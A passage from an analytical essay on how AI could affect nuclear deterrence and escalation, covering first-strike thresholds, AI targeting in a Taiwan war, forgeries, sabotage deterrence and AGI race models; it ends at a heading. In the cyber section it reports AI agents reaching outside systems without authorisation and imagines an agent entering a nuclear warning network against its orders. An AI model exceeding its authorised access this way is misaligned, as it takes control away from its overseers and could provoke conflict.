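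These objections assume that sensors and weapons will keep improving at a familiar pace. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could change the prospects of a disarming strike. Nobody can rule out such a breakthrough, but the country that made it would still have to build thousands of sensors or weapons without the other side noticing and adapting, and many countermeasures don't need AI.

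Much of the disagreement is about how much retaliation is enough to deter. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from the Japanese defence research institute NIDS, reports the optimists' view that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly. In peacetime they are surely right, because no American president would accept losing five cities to destroy China's arsenal. But a president who believed that China was about to attack would be comparing the loss of five cities with the loss of many more, so a vulnerable arsenal might deter less.

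### When striking first looks safer

That comparison is the one in the condition for a first strike. If *A* is the damage from striking first, *B* the damage from being struck first and *q* the chance that the enemy is about to attack, and if waiting costs nothing when no attack comes, striking first pays when

*q* > *A* / *B*.

Suppose *B* is 100. If the attacker can find few of the enemy's weapons, *A* might be 80, and the attacker's leader would have to think an enemy attack more than 80 per cent likely before striking. If better sensors and defences reduce *A* to 20, believing an attack just over 20 per cent likely would be enough, even if the enemy has done nothing to become more threatening.

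Fear on one side then increases fear on the other. Suppose each government sees a 10 per cent chance that the other will attack no matter what. Leaders judge damage differently, so assume an otherwise peaceful leader's threshold for striking is equally likely to fall anywhere within 0.2 of the calculated figure. When that figure is 0.8, no peaceful leader would strike over a 10 per cent risk, so each government's estimate of the risk stays at 10 per cent.

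When the figure is 0.2, the thresholds run from 0 to 0.4, and a quarter of peaceful leaders would strike in response to a 10 per cent risk of attack. A government that realises this has to raise its estimate of that risk to about 33 per cent, and the other government can reason in the same way. At 33 per cent, about four-fifths of peaceful leaders would strike, which raises the estimate to 83 per cent. At that level all of them would strike, so both governments come to expect war even though both probably want peace.

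Real leaders don't follow such a chain of reasoning to its end, and many would refuse to start a nuclear war at any of these odds. The calculation also treats a certain loss of 20 as equal to a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of losing nothing and a 20 per cent chance of losing 100. A leader could well find the gamble much worse, especially if he could still telephone his opponent. But the example shows that the danger can rise suddenly once weapons are vulnerable enough.

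### Which of the three is most exposed?

The three powers are not equally vulnerable, and China is in the weakest position.

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles on land | Silos | Silos and mobile launchers | Silos and mobile launchers |
| Submarine patrol areas | Tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean | About 3 million, mostly near home | About 3 million, near home |
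| Noise of missile submarines | Probably the quietest in the world | Newest ones may be close to American levels | Uncertain; fairly noisy in 2009, quieter since |

The areas and noise levels come from Stefanick, who had to infer much about the Chinese submarines. The submarines' ports are close to American allies, whose sensors could detect them leaving. But he quotes a retired American naval intelligence officer who said in 2018 that the United States could not count on finding them in a crisis. Russia has similar geography, but it has about seven times as many warheads as China.

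CSIS considers China's forces much more vulnerable to a disarming strike in the near term than their numbers suggest, because China has concentrated on silos. Carnegie Endowment's *Impact on Strategic Stability* (2018) reports that some Chinese strategists agree with Western scholars who think the United States might be able to destroy all of China's nuclear weapons in a first strike. China has since enlarged its arsenal, but in 2026 CGSR, a research centre at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, still found that Russia and China appear to consider themselves vulnerable.

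Because of this imbalance, better detection would mainly lower the American threshold for striking first. Neither Russia nor China could save itself by attacking first, since American submarines would survive and *A* would stay close to *B*. But their leaders still have a reason to use their weapons early, before losing them. Defense Priorities, a Washington research group, describes the fear that smaller nuclear states will "go early and go massively" for this reason. China's arsenal is no longer small, but Chinese leaders who thought an American strike was coming would face some of the same pressure.

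### Why a mistaken belief can be dangerous

Leaders act on their own estimates of *A* and *q*, which may be wrong. If a president thinks an enemy attack is 30 per cent likely, he expects an average loss of 30 from waiting. If an AI then persuades him that a first strike would bring a loss of 20 when the true figure is 80, he will strike expecting to reduce his country's loss, but will instead raise it from an average of 30 to 80.

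*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) explains that such mistakes are most likely with new technology because people often believe at first that a system works better than it does. Later, they may distrust a system that has become reliable. The early stage is particularly risky for counterforce because an attacker's exaggerated confidence and a victim's exaggerated fear both make a first strike seem more likely.

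A country that wrongly fears its weapons can be found is hard to reassure. To prove to China that it cannot find Chinese submarines, the United States would have to reveal how its sensors work, and Beijing might still suspect a secret programme. Chinese planners also have to prepare for what American AI might do in 2040, since the weapons they build now should still be in service then. So even if the sceptics are right about the limits of every sensor, China might still put its forces on higher alert. In a crisis, American officers would see that alert and could take it as preparation for an attack.

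### More weapons, better hiding or a faster launch

States that feel vulnerable can build more weapons. Lieber and Press (2023), in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, expected China to double its deliverable warheads from about 350 to 700 within a few years. Extra silos force an attacker to use more warheads, but extra warheads alone can add less security than hiding existing ones better. If China had 620 warheads, an attack that destroyed 95 per cent would leave it with 31. Expanding to 1,000 would raise that to 50, but keeping 620 and hiding them well enough to cut the attacker's success to 85 per cent would leave 93.

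Hiding weapons better, with decoys, nets and quieter submarines, also threatens the United States less than adding warheads that could strike it. New warheads also give Washington a reason to build more of its own. Russia's Poseidon torpedo is another kind of response, since it would bypass a missile shield.

Launching faster is the most dangerous way for a state to respond to the threat of its weapons being found. A state that can launch on warning of an attack doesn't need its silos to survive, so it can make up for poorly hidden weapons quite cheaply. But it depends on its sensors being right within minutes, and it might be tempted to let AI speed up the decision. Horowitz argues that states confident in their second-strike forces are less likely to use AI in such risky ways. If so, it is in the United States' interest for China to be confident that its weapons would survive.

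Lieber and Press draw nearly the opposite lesson. They want the United States to improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal, because they do not believe that deterrence will last by itself. If a nuclear war began, destroying enemy missiles before launch could save millions of American lives. But every improvement would also give Beijing and Moscow another reason to fire sooner. The advice therefore makes much more sense if war is fairly likely whatever Washington does than if fear of a first strike is one of the main ways it could start.

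## Could AI turn a conventional war into a nuclear one?

A government fighting a conventional war near its enemy's nuclear forces can damage them without planning a first strike. In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), the political scientist Barry Posen warned that NATO, in defending Western Europe with conventional weapons, might damage Soviet nuclear forces badly enough to frighten Moscow into using them. Today the same worry applies most to a war over Taiwan.

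### The third day of a war over Taiwan

Suppose China invades Taiwan in 2030 and the United States joins the fighting. The Atlantic Council's *A rising nuclear double-threat in East Asia* says it is plausible that, within five to ten years, Beijing will see conditions as more favourable for using force. By the third day of the war, Chinese missiles have hit the American base on Guam and damaged an aircraft carrier. To prevent the next salvo, American commanders want to destroy the missile launchers, the radars that help to find ships and aircraft, and the command posts that direct the attack. AI software searches satellite images and intercepted signals and gives the commanders a ranked list of targets.

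Many of these targets could also serve China's nuclear force. Software that recognises a DF-26 launcher in a picture cannot see whether its missile has a conventional or a nuclear warhead. If one launcher in ten had a nuclear role and the Americans destroyed 30, about three of them would be nuclear, even if the software never mistook a lorry for a launcher. (The real share is secret.)

Saalman reports that China is thought to gather and analyse its early-warning data at joint theatre command posts, which also direct conventional forces. If the United States bombed the headquarters running the invasion, it could therefore cut off some of Beijing's warning of a nuclear attack. China could probably still retaliate, since its launch orders are likely to bypass these headquarters, but its leaders would know less about any incoming attack.

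The United States and Russia also share equipment between nuclear and conventional forces. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (SIPRI, 2025) cites American satellites that warn of both nuclear and conventional missiles, and Russia's Iskander launcher, which fires short-range missiles of both kinds. According to NSI (2021), states had various reasons for placing nuclear and conventional systems together during the Cold War, so a shared site is not necessarily intended as a trap for the enemy.

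### How the strikes would look from Beijing

*Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) argues that conventional weapons are increasingly able to threaten command and warning systems shared by nuclear and conventional forces, even those in space or far from the fighting. It names two ways this could lead to nuclear war, besides the familiar pressure to strike before the enemy does.

Acton calls one route to nuclear war "misinterpreted warning". In the Taiwan example, American officers destroy two radars to protect their aircraft, and Chinese leaders conclude that Washington is blinding them before a nuclear attack. He calls another the "damage-limitation window". If China attacked American warning satellites to get its conventional missiles past the defences on Guam, the United States would also become less able to intercept Chinese nuclear missiles. American leaders might then feel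 pressure to attack China's nuclear forces while they still had some chance of limiting the damage to their own country.

The radar strikes are more alarming if Chinese leaders do not expect them in a conventional war. Suppose that before the strikes they put the chance that Washington is preparing a disarming attack at 1 per cent. The United States would almost certainly destroy the radars before such an attack. If Chinese leaders expect it to destroy them in half of all conventional campaigns too, the strikes should raise their estimate only to about 2 per cent. If they expect this in only one conventional campaign in 20, the strikes should raise it to about 17 per cent.

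A policy of sparing warning radars is still sensible because it makes strikes on them rarer. But the better known the policy is, the more deliberate a mistaken strike will look, so one wrong entry in a target list could do more harm than it would under a less careful policy.

China might then disperse its mobile missiles and fit warheads to them so that it could retaliate against a nuclear strike. American satellites would detect the movement, and software that searches for launchers would add the newly visible ones to the list. Officers in Washington might read the dispersal as preparation for a nuclear attack.

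### More targets and less time for each

Software can propose targets much faster than people can check them. If ten officers each work 12 hours a day and review 20 targets a day between them, they can spend six hours of work on each target, which is enough to check whether a bunker also serves a nuclear unit. If the software proposes 1,000 targets a day, they have about seven minutes for each.

*The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) says that Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems produced targets in Gaza faster than analysts could independently verify them. The Israeli army says its analysts do check them. The paper also cites an Indian officer who claimed 94 per cent accuracy for an AI targeting system that India used in 2025, from which Nazir and Imtiaz infer that about one strike in 17 may be wrong. It isn't clear what the officer was measuring, but if the figure applies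 to each target, an air force that attacked 50 targets would make three mistakes on average.

Faster campaigns also leave less time for diplomacy. An air campaign that would once have taken two weeks to destroy China's coastal radars might take two days, ending before Washington had explained its purpose to Beijing. SIPRI thinks a state that stores its warheads apart from its missiles, as China mostly does, has some protection against a hasty mistake because it needs longer to launch. That protection may be shrinking. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) quotes a retired Chinese Rocket Force officer who said in 2020 that China could retaliate before enemy weapons landed, though he may have been exaggerating to deter an attack.

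### Signals, and the submarine B-59

Governments at war also need to tell each other what they do not intend to do. The United States might pull a carrier back 300 kilometres to show that it does not want to attack the Chinese mainland. A Chinese system that predicts American behaviour from past naval movements could classify this as a ship moving out of missile range before a major strike. SIPRI explains that AI is good at predictions based on physical laws, such as where a missile will land, but may fail to infer intentions from actions. According to an essay for the Hudson Institute, planners in Beijing who trusted AI predictions of American behaviour might discount what Washington told them.

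People misread signals too. The best-known case occurred on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, when American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 in the Atlantic and dropped small practice charges on it, the US Navy's signal to surface. Washington had sent Moscow a description of the procedure a few days earlier, but the crew had never received it. They were out of contact with Moscow, their batteries were running down and the temperature on board had passed 45°C. The Americans did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo.

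Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on board, recalled decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun and ordered his men to ready the nuclear torpedo. In Orlov's account, Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, helped calm him down. Arkhipov thought the greatest danger came after they surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead and fired close to the submarine. He said the captain might have believed he was under attack and dived at once. Other veterans doubt that anyone came close to firing the torpedo.

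The destroyers' crews had been trying to avoid a battle. An uncrewed submarine in the same position would have had neither an exhausted captain nor an officer like Arkhipov to restrain him. It would have followed whatever rule its designers had written for nearby explosions, and they would have had to anticipate that an explosion could be a signal to surface.

### When the vessels have no crews

Encounters between uncrewed craft are likely to become common in the western Pacific. Breaking Defense (2024) reports on a war game by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution about how American and Chinese drones and uncrewed vessels could avoid collisions. The resulting study found the present air and sea rules inadequate, ambiguous or inapplicable to uncrewed craft. For example, the rules at sea require every vessel to keep a lookout by sight and hearing. The players concluded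 that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules even if China refused, because predictable behaviour by one side alone makes accidents less likely.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a fear of "flash wars", in which autonomous weapons escalate faster than people can follow. Suppose two opposing drone patrols each have orders to send two craft for every one that approaches, and each response takes ten seconds. If one drone strayed off course, the two sides would escalate to a response of 64 craft within a minute. Any competent designer would set a limit, but each side would have to choose it without knowing the other's rules.

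The main experimental evidence about autonomous weapons is a war game that RAND describes in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The game is set in a future where China dominates East Asia while the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance its power, and all four countries have autonomous weapons. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation published an account of the moves.

| Move | Result |
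|---|---|
| The United States uses a cyberattack to cut a Chinese carrier off from its AI decision system | Little effect, because the carrier is not very modern |
| Japan and the United States hold exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands, with their ships' missile defences fully automatic | China only watches |
| China, on its AI's advice, blockades one Japanese port with one destroyer | The Americans cannot see the point, and the blockade fails |
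| China uses submarines and drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port | An uncrewed cargo ship sinks |
| Japan and the United States start hunting the submarines | China shoots down uncrewed aircraft |
| Japan and the United States sink a Chinese submarine with a crew | The first people die |
| China fires missiles at the Japanese and American fleets | Ships are damaged and people die; the fleets withdraw and China declares victory |

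Nobody used nuclear weapons, but the American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if the game had continued. Yuna Wong, who worked on the game, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the machines escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage, and that the first deaths turned the exercise into "a different game".

RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems caused inadvertent escalation, but the published moves more clearly support a different explanation. Human players decided to sink the submarine after coming to see China's behaviour as unacceptable. China's machines contributed by doing something the Americans could not interpret, and China probably attacked the cargo ship and the aircraft more readily because nobody was on board. This was also a single game, and other players might have stopped at the blockade.

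The same game supports a more hopeful view of uncrewed weapons. RAND judged escalation most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire, and least likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, because a government that loses only machines has less reason to retaliate. Two past incidents fit that reasoning. After Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. When a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided in 2001, by contrast, the Chinese pilot died, China held the 24 Americans for 11 days, and the two governments had a serious crisis.

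But a government that expects its rival to tolerate the loss of a drone may shoot down more drones. In the war game, the Chinese players lost a submarine and its crew after attacking what had seemed fairly safe targets. Uncrewed weapons may therefore make first shots more frequent but each one less dangerous, and there are too few cases to tell which effect is larger.

### Missiles near Pakistan's nuclear headquarters

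India and Pakistan came closer to the Taiwan scenario in May 2025 than the three great powers ever have. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India attacked sites in Pakistan on 7 May, and the fighting escalated over four days. On 10 May, India fired BrahMos missiles, which fly at almost three times the speed of sound, at several Pakistani air bases. One of the bases, Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, is close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

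Su and colleagues report that an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the armed forces had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. At its speed, the missile would cover about 30 to 45 kilometres in that time, so either Pakistan detected it very late or the adviser was counting only the last part of its flight. He also had a reason to stress how dangerous the Indian attack had been. India is not known to put nuclear warheads on this missile, and Pakistan did not respond as though it carried one.

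India's intended targets are in dispute. The Arms Control Association describes the episode as an attack on infrastructure related to nuclear weapons. India says that it attacked military air bases, and its air force denied hitting the Kirana Hills, another site that people have linked to Pakistan's nuclear programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency found no sign of a radiation leak in Pakistan. Both descriptions can be honest, because Nur Khan is a legitimate target in a conventional war and a missile landing there would also frighten a nuclear commander.

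AI's part in this was probably small. Su and colleagues, citing a Pakistani research centre, say the missiles had AI-based guidance and target recognition, but Indian officers chose the air base and could have hit it with older guidance. The fighting stopped the same day. Some analysts conclude that both governments can keep a conventional war below the nuclear threshold. Others think the danger at Nur Khan frightened both governments and Washington into a ceasefire. Neither government's survival was at stake and both could claim to have won, advantages that would be absent in a war over Taiwan.

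### Intruders in the network

States constantly spy on each other's military networks. Code meant to copy information looks much like code meant to destroy it later, so engineers who find an intruder in a warning system may not be able to tell whether it is there to spy or to attack. Acton counts misread espionage among the main dangers to command systems that nuclear and conventional forces share. Su and colleagues report that a group of Chinese and American experts identified other cyber risks, such as an attack on a shared system by someone who did not mean to affect nuclear operations, and an attack by a third party that wanted to provoke a war.

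AI can help attackers find weaknesses faster, and automation gives them more systems to attack. *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance* (Ariga, 2026) describes how a missile warning in Northeast Asia would pass through sensors, automated processing, data links and command networks before it reached a person. Each layer speeds up the warning but also gives attackers another way in.

Several times in 2026, AI agents that companies were testing reached real outside systems without authorisation. Both the agents and those systems had some route to the internet, so the incidents are weak evidence about whether an agent could get into an isolated nuclear network, let alone forge a valid launch order.

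They are better evidence about whether an agent stays within its instructions. A US intelligence agency might send an agent to explore the supply network of China's conventional forces and forbid it to touch anything nuclear. If the agent followed a connection into a nuclear warning system anyway, the Chinese engineers who found it would see only that American code had got in during a war. The United States could truthfully say it hadn't ordered the intrusion, but China would find that hard to believe.

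### Forged voices

According to Nazir and Imtiaz, a fake recording of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert spread on social media during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, along with fake satellite pictures of wrecked airfields. They argue that such forgeries can do harm even if nobody fully believes them, because uncertainty can make caution look like weakness. There is no public evidence that these forgeries influenced either government.

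A hoax made without AI influenced a crisis between nuclear-armed India and Pakistan in November 2008. While Indian troops were fighting terrorists in Mumbai, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister telephoned Pakistan's president and threatened war, and Pakistan put its air force on high alert. The caller only had to sound convincing and get an official to put him through. With AI, he could also have imitated the minister's voice.

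A forged video could persuade a crowd, a local commander or a tired leader that the enemy had already decided on war, though it could not directly cause a nuclear launch, because crews check orders against codes. Leaders could call the other government to ask whether the video was real, but it might not answer. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined to take his American counterpart's call.

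### Reasons to expect restraint

Kroenig and Massa, in *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?*, think the danger is overstated. They reject the idea that a leader has to use his nuclear weapons or lose them. In the Taiwan example, Xi Jinping might lose three nuclear launchers out of several hundred weapons. If he fired the rest, he would lose his country, so he would do better to accept the loss and keep the remaining weapons as a deterrent. They also note that states have often used dual-capable weapons in conventional wars without causing a nuclear one. Such weapons may even help deter an attack, since an enemy who fears hitting nuclear missiles may leave the conventional ones alone.

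The war in Ukraine gives their argument some support. Su and colleagues report that AI-guided Ukrainian drones damaged Russian early-warning radars and early-warning aircraft in 2024 and 2025, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had little reason to expect a nuclear attack through the gap in its radar cover. Russian leaders would have had much more to fear if the United States had hit the same radars with American missiles. Even with Ukraine carrying out the radar strikes, American officials were worried enough to raise them with Kyiv.

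Kroenig and Massa's argument is strongest when losses are few and slow. It is weaker if Chinese leaders lose their radars, command posts and some of their launchers within two days, because they might doubt that enough weapons would survive to deter anyone. They might also turn to limited nuclear use, such as an explosion over empty sea, to stop the bombing.

Better intelligence could prevent some of the strikes. In May 1999 American bombers destroyed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA had picked the wrong building and the databases meant to catch such errors listed the embassy at an old address. Software that compared the target with recent pictures, telephone listings and diplomatic records might well have caught the mistake. Similar software could warn an officer that a bunker near Taiwan exchanges signals with a nuclear unit, and could check 1,000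 targets a day, which a team of ten people could not do.

To do this, the United States would need to know which Chinese sites have a nuclear role. China could provide a list of sites to spare in a conventional war, but the United States could also use that list to plan a first strike.

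## Could the contest for AI itself lead to nuclear war?

Countries could also go to war over AI. In a 2017 post, Musk called competition between countries for AI superiority the most likely cause of a third world war. He suggested that an AI might start such a war by deciding to strike first. Strategists have since described another way the competition could lead to fighting.

### The motive to attack early

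The competition is increasingly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that is at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. Some researchers expect AGI to speed up its own development and soon produce superintelligence, which would be far better than people at nearly all mental work. If only one state had superintelligence, it might quickly invent weapons that made its rivals' nuclear forces useless, such as a reliable missile defence.

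Suppose that in 2029 China's intelligence services report that an American company will have superintelligence within a year. China can still retaliate against a nuclear attack, but its leaders fear that by 2031 it won't be able to. Washington promises never to exploit its advantage, but nobody could punish a future president for breaking the promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. It can lead a government to prefer war now, while its deterrent still works, to a peace that leaves it at its rival's mercy.

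A war over AI would be a preventive war. Leaders would start it deliberately, perhaps before anyone had built the AI they feared. Musk contrasted a war started by leaders with one started by an AI, which leaves out a war that leaders start because of AI.

Let *r* be the probability, in a leader's mind, that the rival will gain such dominance and abuse it. Let *s* be the chance that an attack would stop the rival's project, and *n* the chance that the attack would lead to nuclear war. If the leader thinks domination would be as bad as nuclear war, attacking looks better than waiting when

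*s* × *r* > *n*.

If an attack on a rival's AI project has a 50 per cent chance of working, a leader would accept up to a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war if they thought domination by the rival was 10 per cent likely, and up to a 30 per cent risk if they thought it was 60 per cent likely. The formula leaves out the other harms of war, and an attack might only delay the project by a year. But it shows that the danger depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right.

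RAND exercises about how the US government might respond to AGI give this some support. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report that participants who thought the first country to get AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. An aggressive response need not be military, though. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also treat leaders' beliefs as central to the risk. The newsletter Import AI concludes from their work that teaching politicians how powerful AI may become could make war more likely.

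Official statements show that governments care about winning the AI race, but not that they would fight over it, since none of the three statements below threatened an attack. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 called it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. That month China's premier, Li Qiang, warned against letting a few countries and companies monopolise AI and proposed an international organisation for cooperation. In 2017 Putin had also objected to a monopoly.

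History also gives some reason to doubt that the contest for AI would lead to nuclear war. Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had the atomic bomb, and Stalin responded with spies and a bomb programme. Some American officers wanted a preventive war before the Soviet arsenal grew, but Truman rejected the idea. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The Soviet Union still had tens of thousands of warheads as it lost its allies and economic strength and then collapsed, but it did not start a war to prevent this. However, Soviet leaders could be confident that nobody would invade, and a government that expects a rival to build superintelligence might not be.

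### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, think the motive to attack is strong enough to support a system of deterrence. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each great power would warn the others that it would sabotage any project that seems about to give one of them superintelligence. If the threat is believable, none of them would attempt such a project.

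The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state would begin with espionage, to learn what its rival is building and where. It could then interfere secretly, for example by bribing an employee to corrupt the training data, or by altering the software so that the finished AI performs badly. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant. It could then physically attack data centres and, in the worst case, threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are not advocating attacks, and they think physical ones would probably be unnecessary.

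MAIM threatens to stop an AI project before it succeeds, whereas mutual assured destruction threatens to punish an attacker afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) therefore argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the threat can work even if the victim never learns who carried out the sabotage. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

### What would a rival be able to see?

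The threat of sabotage deters only if states can tell how far their rivals have got with AI. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than MAIM's supporters admit. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre by its size and heat, but not whether its computers are training a dangerous new system or answering customers' questions. Spies might also miss a breakthrough in method, because it could fit in a file.

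Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information could lead a state to attack too early or by mistake, but reply that this is true of any race to superintelligence. They are right that states would fear a rival's progress even without MAIM. But MAIM could make governments more willing to act on that fear, because Hendrycks and Khoja want international norms to become more accepting of sabotage in self-defence.

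Better information can make an attack more or less likely, depending on what it reveals. Beijing could leave a suspicious American data centre alone if it learned that the centre was only running a chatbot, but it would have more reason to strike if it learned that the centre was weeks from superintelligence.

### Where is the red line?

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing a red line at fully autonomous AI research, in which many AI systems design their successors with no people involved. Companies already use AI to help with research, so they could approach this line gradually, and a rival would struggle to tell when they had crossed it. David Abecassis, one of MAIM's critics, objects that such research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, according to most forecasts, it would take months or years.

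They also argue that deterrence can work without exact red lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested them. But a government that shuts down another country's power grid knows that it is attacking, while an AI company that hands a little more of its research to its own software may not think it is doing anything to China.

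### From a data centre to a nuclear war

That American threat also shows how sabotage could lead to nuclear war. A cyberattack on a power plant that supplies a data centre might black out a city and its hospitals, and the president would then have to decide whether it was the kind of attack his generals had warned about.

Physical attacks would be even more dangerous. Russia or China would probably use long-range missiles to hit a data centre in Texas, and American officers could not tell from radar whether the warheads were nuclear. Even if they were all conventional, the president would be dealing with an attack on the American mainland by a nuclear power.

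MAIM's supporters hope the milder steps will be enough, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt these steps will stay available. Cyberattacks have seldom done severe, precisely targeted damage, even in wars between states that are good at them, and AI may help companies find and repair the weaknesses that saboteurs use. If secret sabotage and hacking stopped working, a state could keep its threat credible only with missiles.

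Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that it looks like an escalation. This is hard to do because a company that leaves a way in for Chinese saboteurs also leaves one for thieves and other criminals.

The threat may also fail to deter. Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues point out that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged. If sabotage works only half the time, a state that carries on has a 50 per cent chance of keeping its project. To deter it, the saboteur would have to be almost certain of success or add some further punishment, which means moving towards war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still make a rival spend money on defence and avoid the riskiest kinds of research. That is a smaller benefit than preventing superintelligence.

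They also say that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Russia has more warheads than any other country, so this is perhaps the most worrying case. But a Russian attack on the United States would probably destroy Russia, so its leaders would have to be almost sure that something as bad was coming anyway.

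Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect sabotage to work for only a limited time, because better methods will eventually let developers build advanced AI without enormous data centres. They still think sabotage deserves study, since it could give people more time to make AI safer. They cannot say whether sabotage or an unrestrained race carries the greater nuclear risk.

### A race that fear does not stop

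In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that governments might not slow down even if they thought AGI could destroy them. "Preemption" here means releasing AGI before a rival does, not attacking the rival.

Two identical states are each able to release AGI. Releasing it costs *I*. With probability *π* the AI does what its makers intend and is worth *V*, of which the state that came second gets a share *S*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each state *D*, whichever of them caused it. The expected results are

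first state: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

second state: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares coming first with coming second. Coming first is better whenever

*V* > *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*),

however large *D* is. For the release to be worth its risk, though, the first state's own result has to be positive, which requires a *V* that grows with *D*. Tan calls the values in between the "suicide region", because both states would rush to release an AI that they expect to do them more harm than good.

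For example, suppose *I* is 1, *V* is 10, *π* is one half, and the winner takes everything, so *S* is zero. Tan's comparison leaves out the outcome in the last row of the table.

| Outcome for one state | Catastrophe costs 20 | Catastrophe costs 200 |
|---|---|---|
| It releases AGI first | −6 | −96 |
| Its rival releases AGI first | −10 | −100 |
| Neither releases AGI | 0 | 0 |

Coming first is better by 4 in both columns, although the catastrophe in the second is ten times as bad. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that holds back can expect to survive. There, a first strike makes sense only if the prize, *V*, is greater than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*, where *π* is now the chance of disarming the enemy completely. With the same numbers, the prize would have to be worth more than 22 in the first column and 202 in the second, so a more destructive war is a stronger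 deterrent.

But the same formula determines when releasing AGI is worth its risk if the winner takes everything. Tan's two cases differ only because he assumes that waiting keeps the peace in the nuclear case, while in the AI case the rival releases AGI anyway. He defends the assumption about AI by saying that the race has already begun. If each state could be confident that the other would hold back, both would choose the zero in the last row. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that shared catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation.

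Tan also assumes that the winner will dominate the loser completely. In the example, though, both states would still rush if the loser kept a quarter of the value, and would stop only if it kept at least 40 per cent. So the rush requires a very unequal result, but not complete dominance.

Neither state in the model can attack, so war is impossible. Suppose instead that one state could stop its rival by attacking, at an expected loss of 50, and would then release nothing itself. If the catastrophe means a loss of 20, attacking is much worse than racing. If it means a loss of 200, attacking is better, because the payoff is −50 for attacking and −96 for racing. Fear of runaway AI might therefore lead a state to attack even when that fear is too weak to stop it from racing.

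### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept for the sake of argument that AGI may come soon and bring dominance, but conclude that racing is still against a country's own interest. They start with the payoffs that supporters of a race seem to have in mind, and then change two of the payoffs. The numbers they use only rank the outcomes from worst to best, so the size of the gaps between them doesn't matter.

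| | Neither races | Only one races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing | 3 each | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 each |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 3 each | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other | 1 each |

With the first set of payoffs, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of a two-sided race because it would leave less time to make AI safe, negotiate agreements or calm a nuclear crisis. They also count preventive war among its dangers. They lower the value of racing alone because coming first may not bring dominance. A country then gains nothing by racing if the other holds back.

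But it still does better by racing if the other country races, since 1 is more than 0. A government that suspects its rival of racing could therefore start a race that neither wanted. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that no rival is certain to race, and that a country makes its rival more likely to race by racing itself. In 2025 they did not think a true race had begun, because governments were investing fairly little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and companies gave away many leading models. Those conditions could change much faster than a government could build trust with its rival.

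### Would coming first bring dominance?

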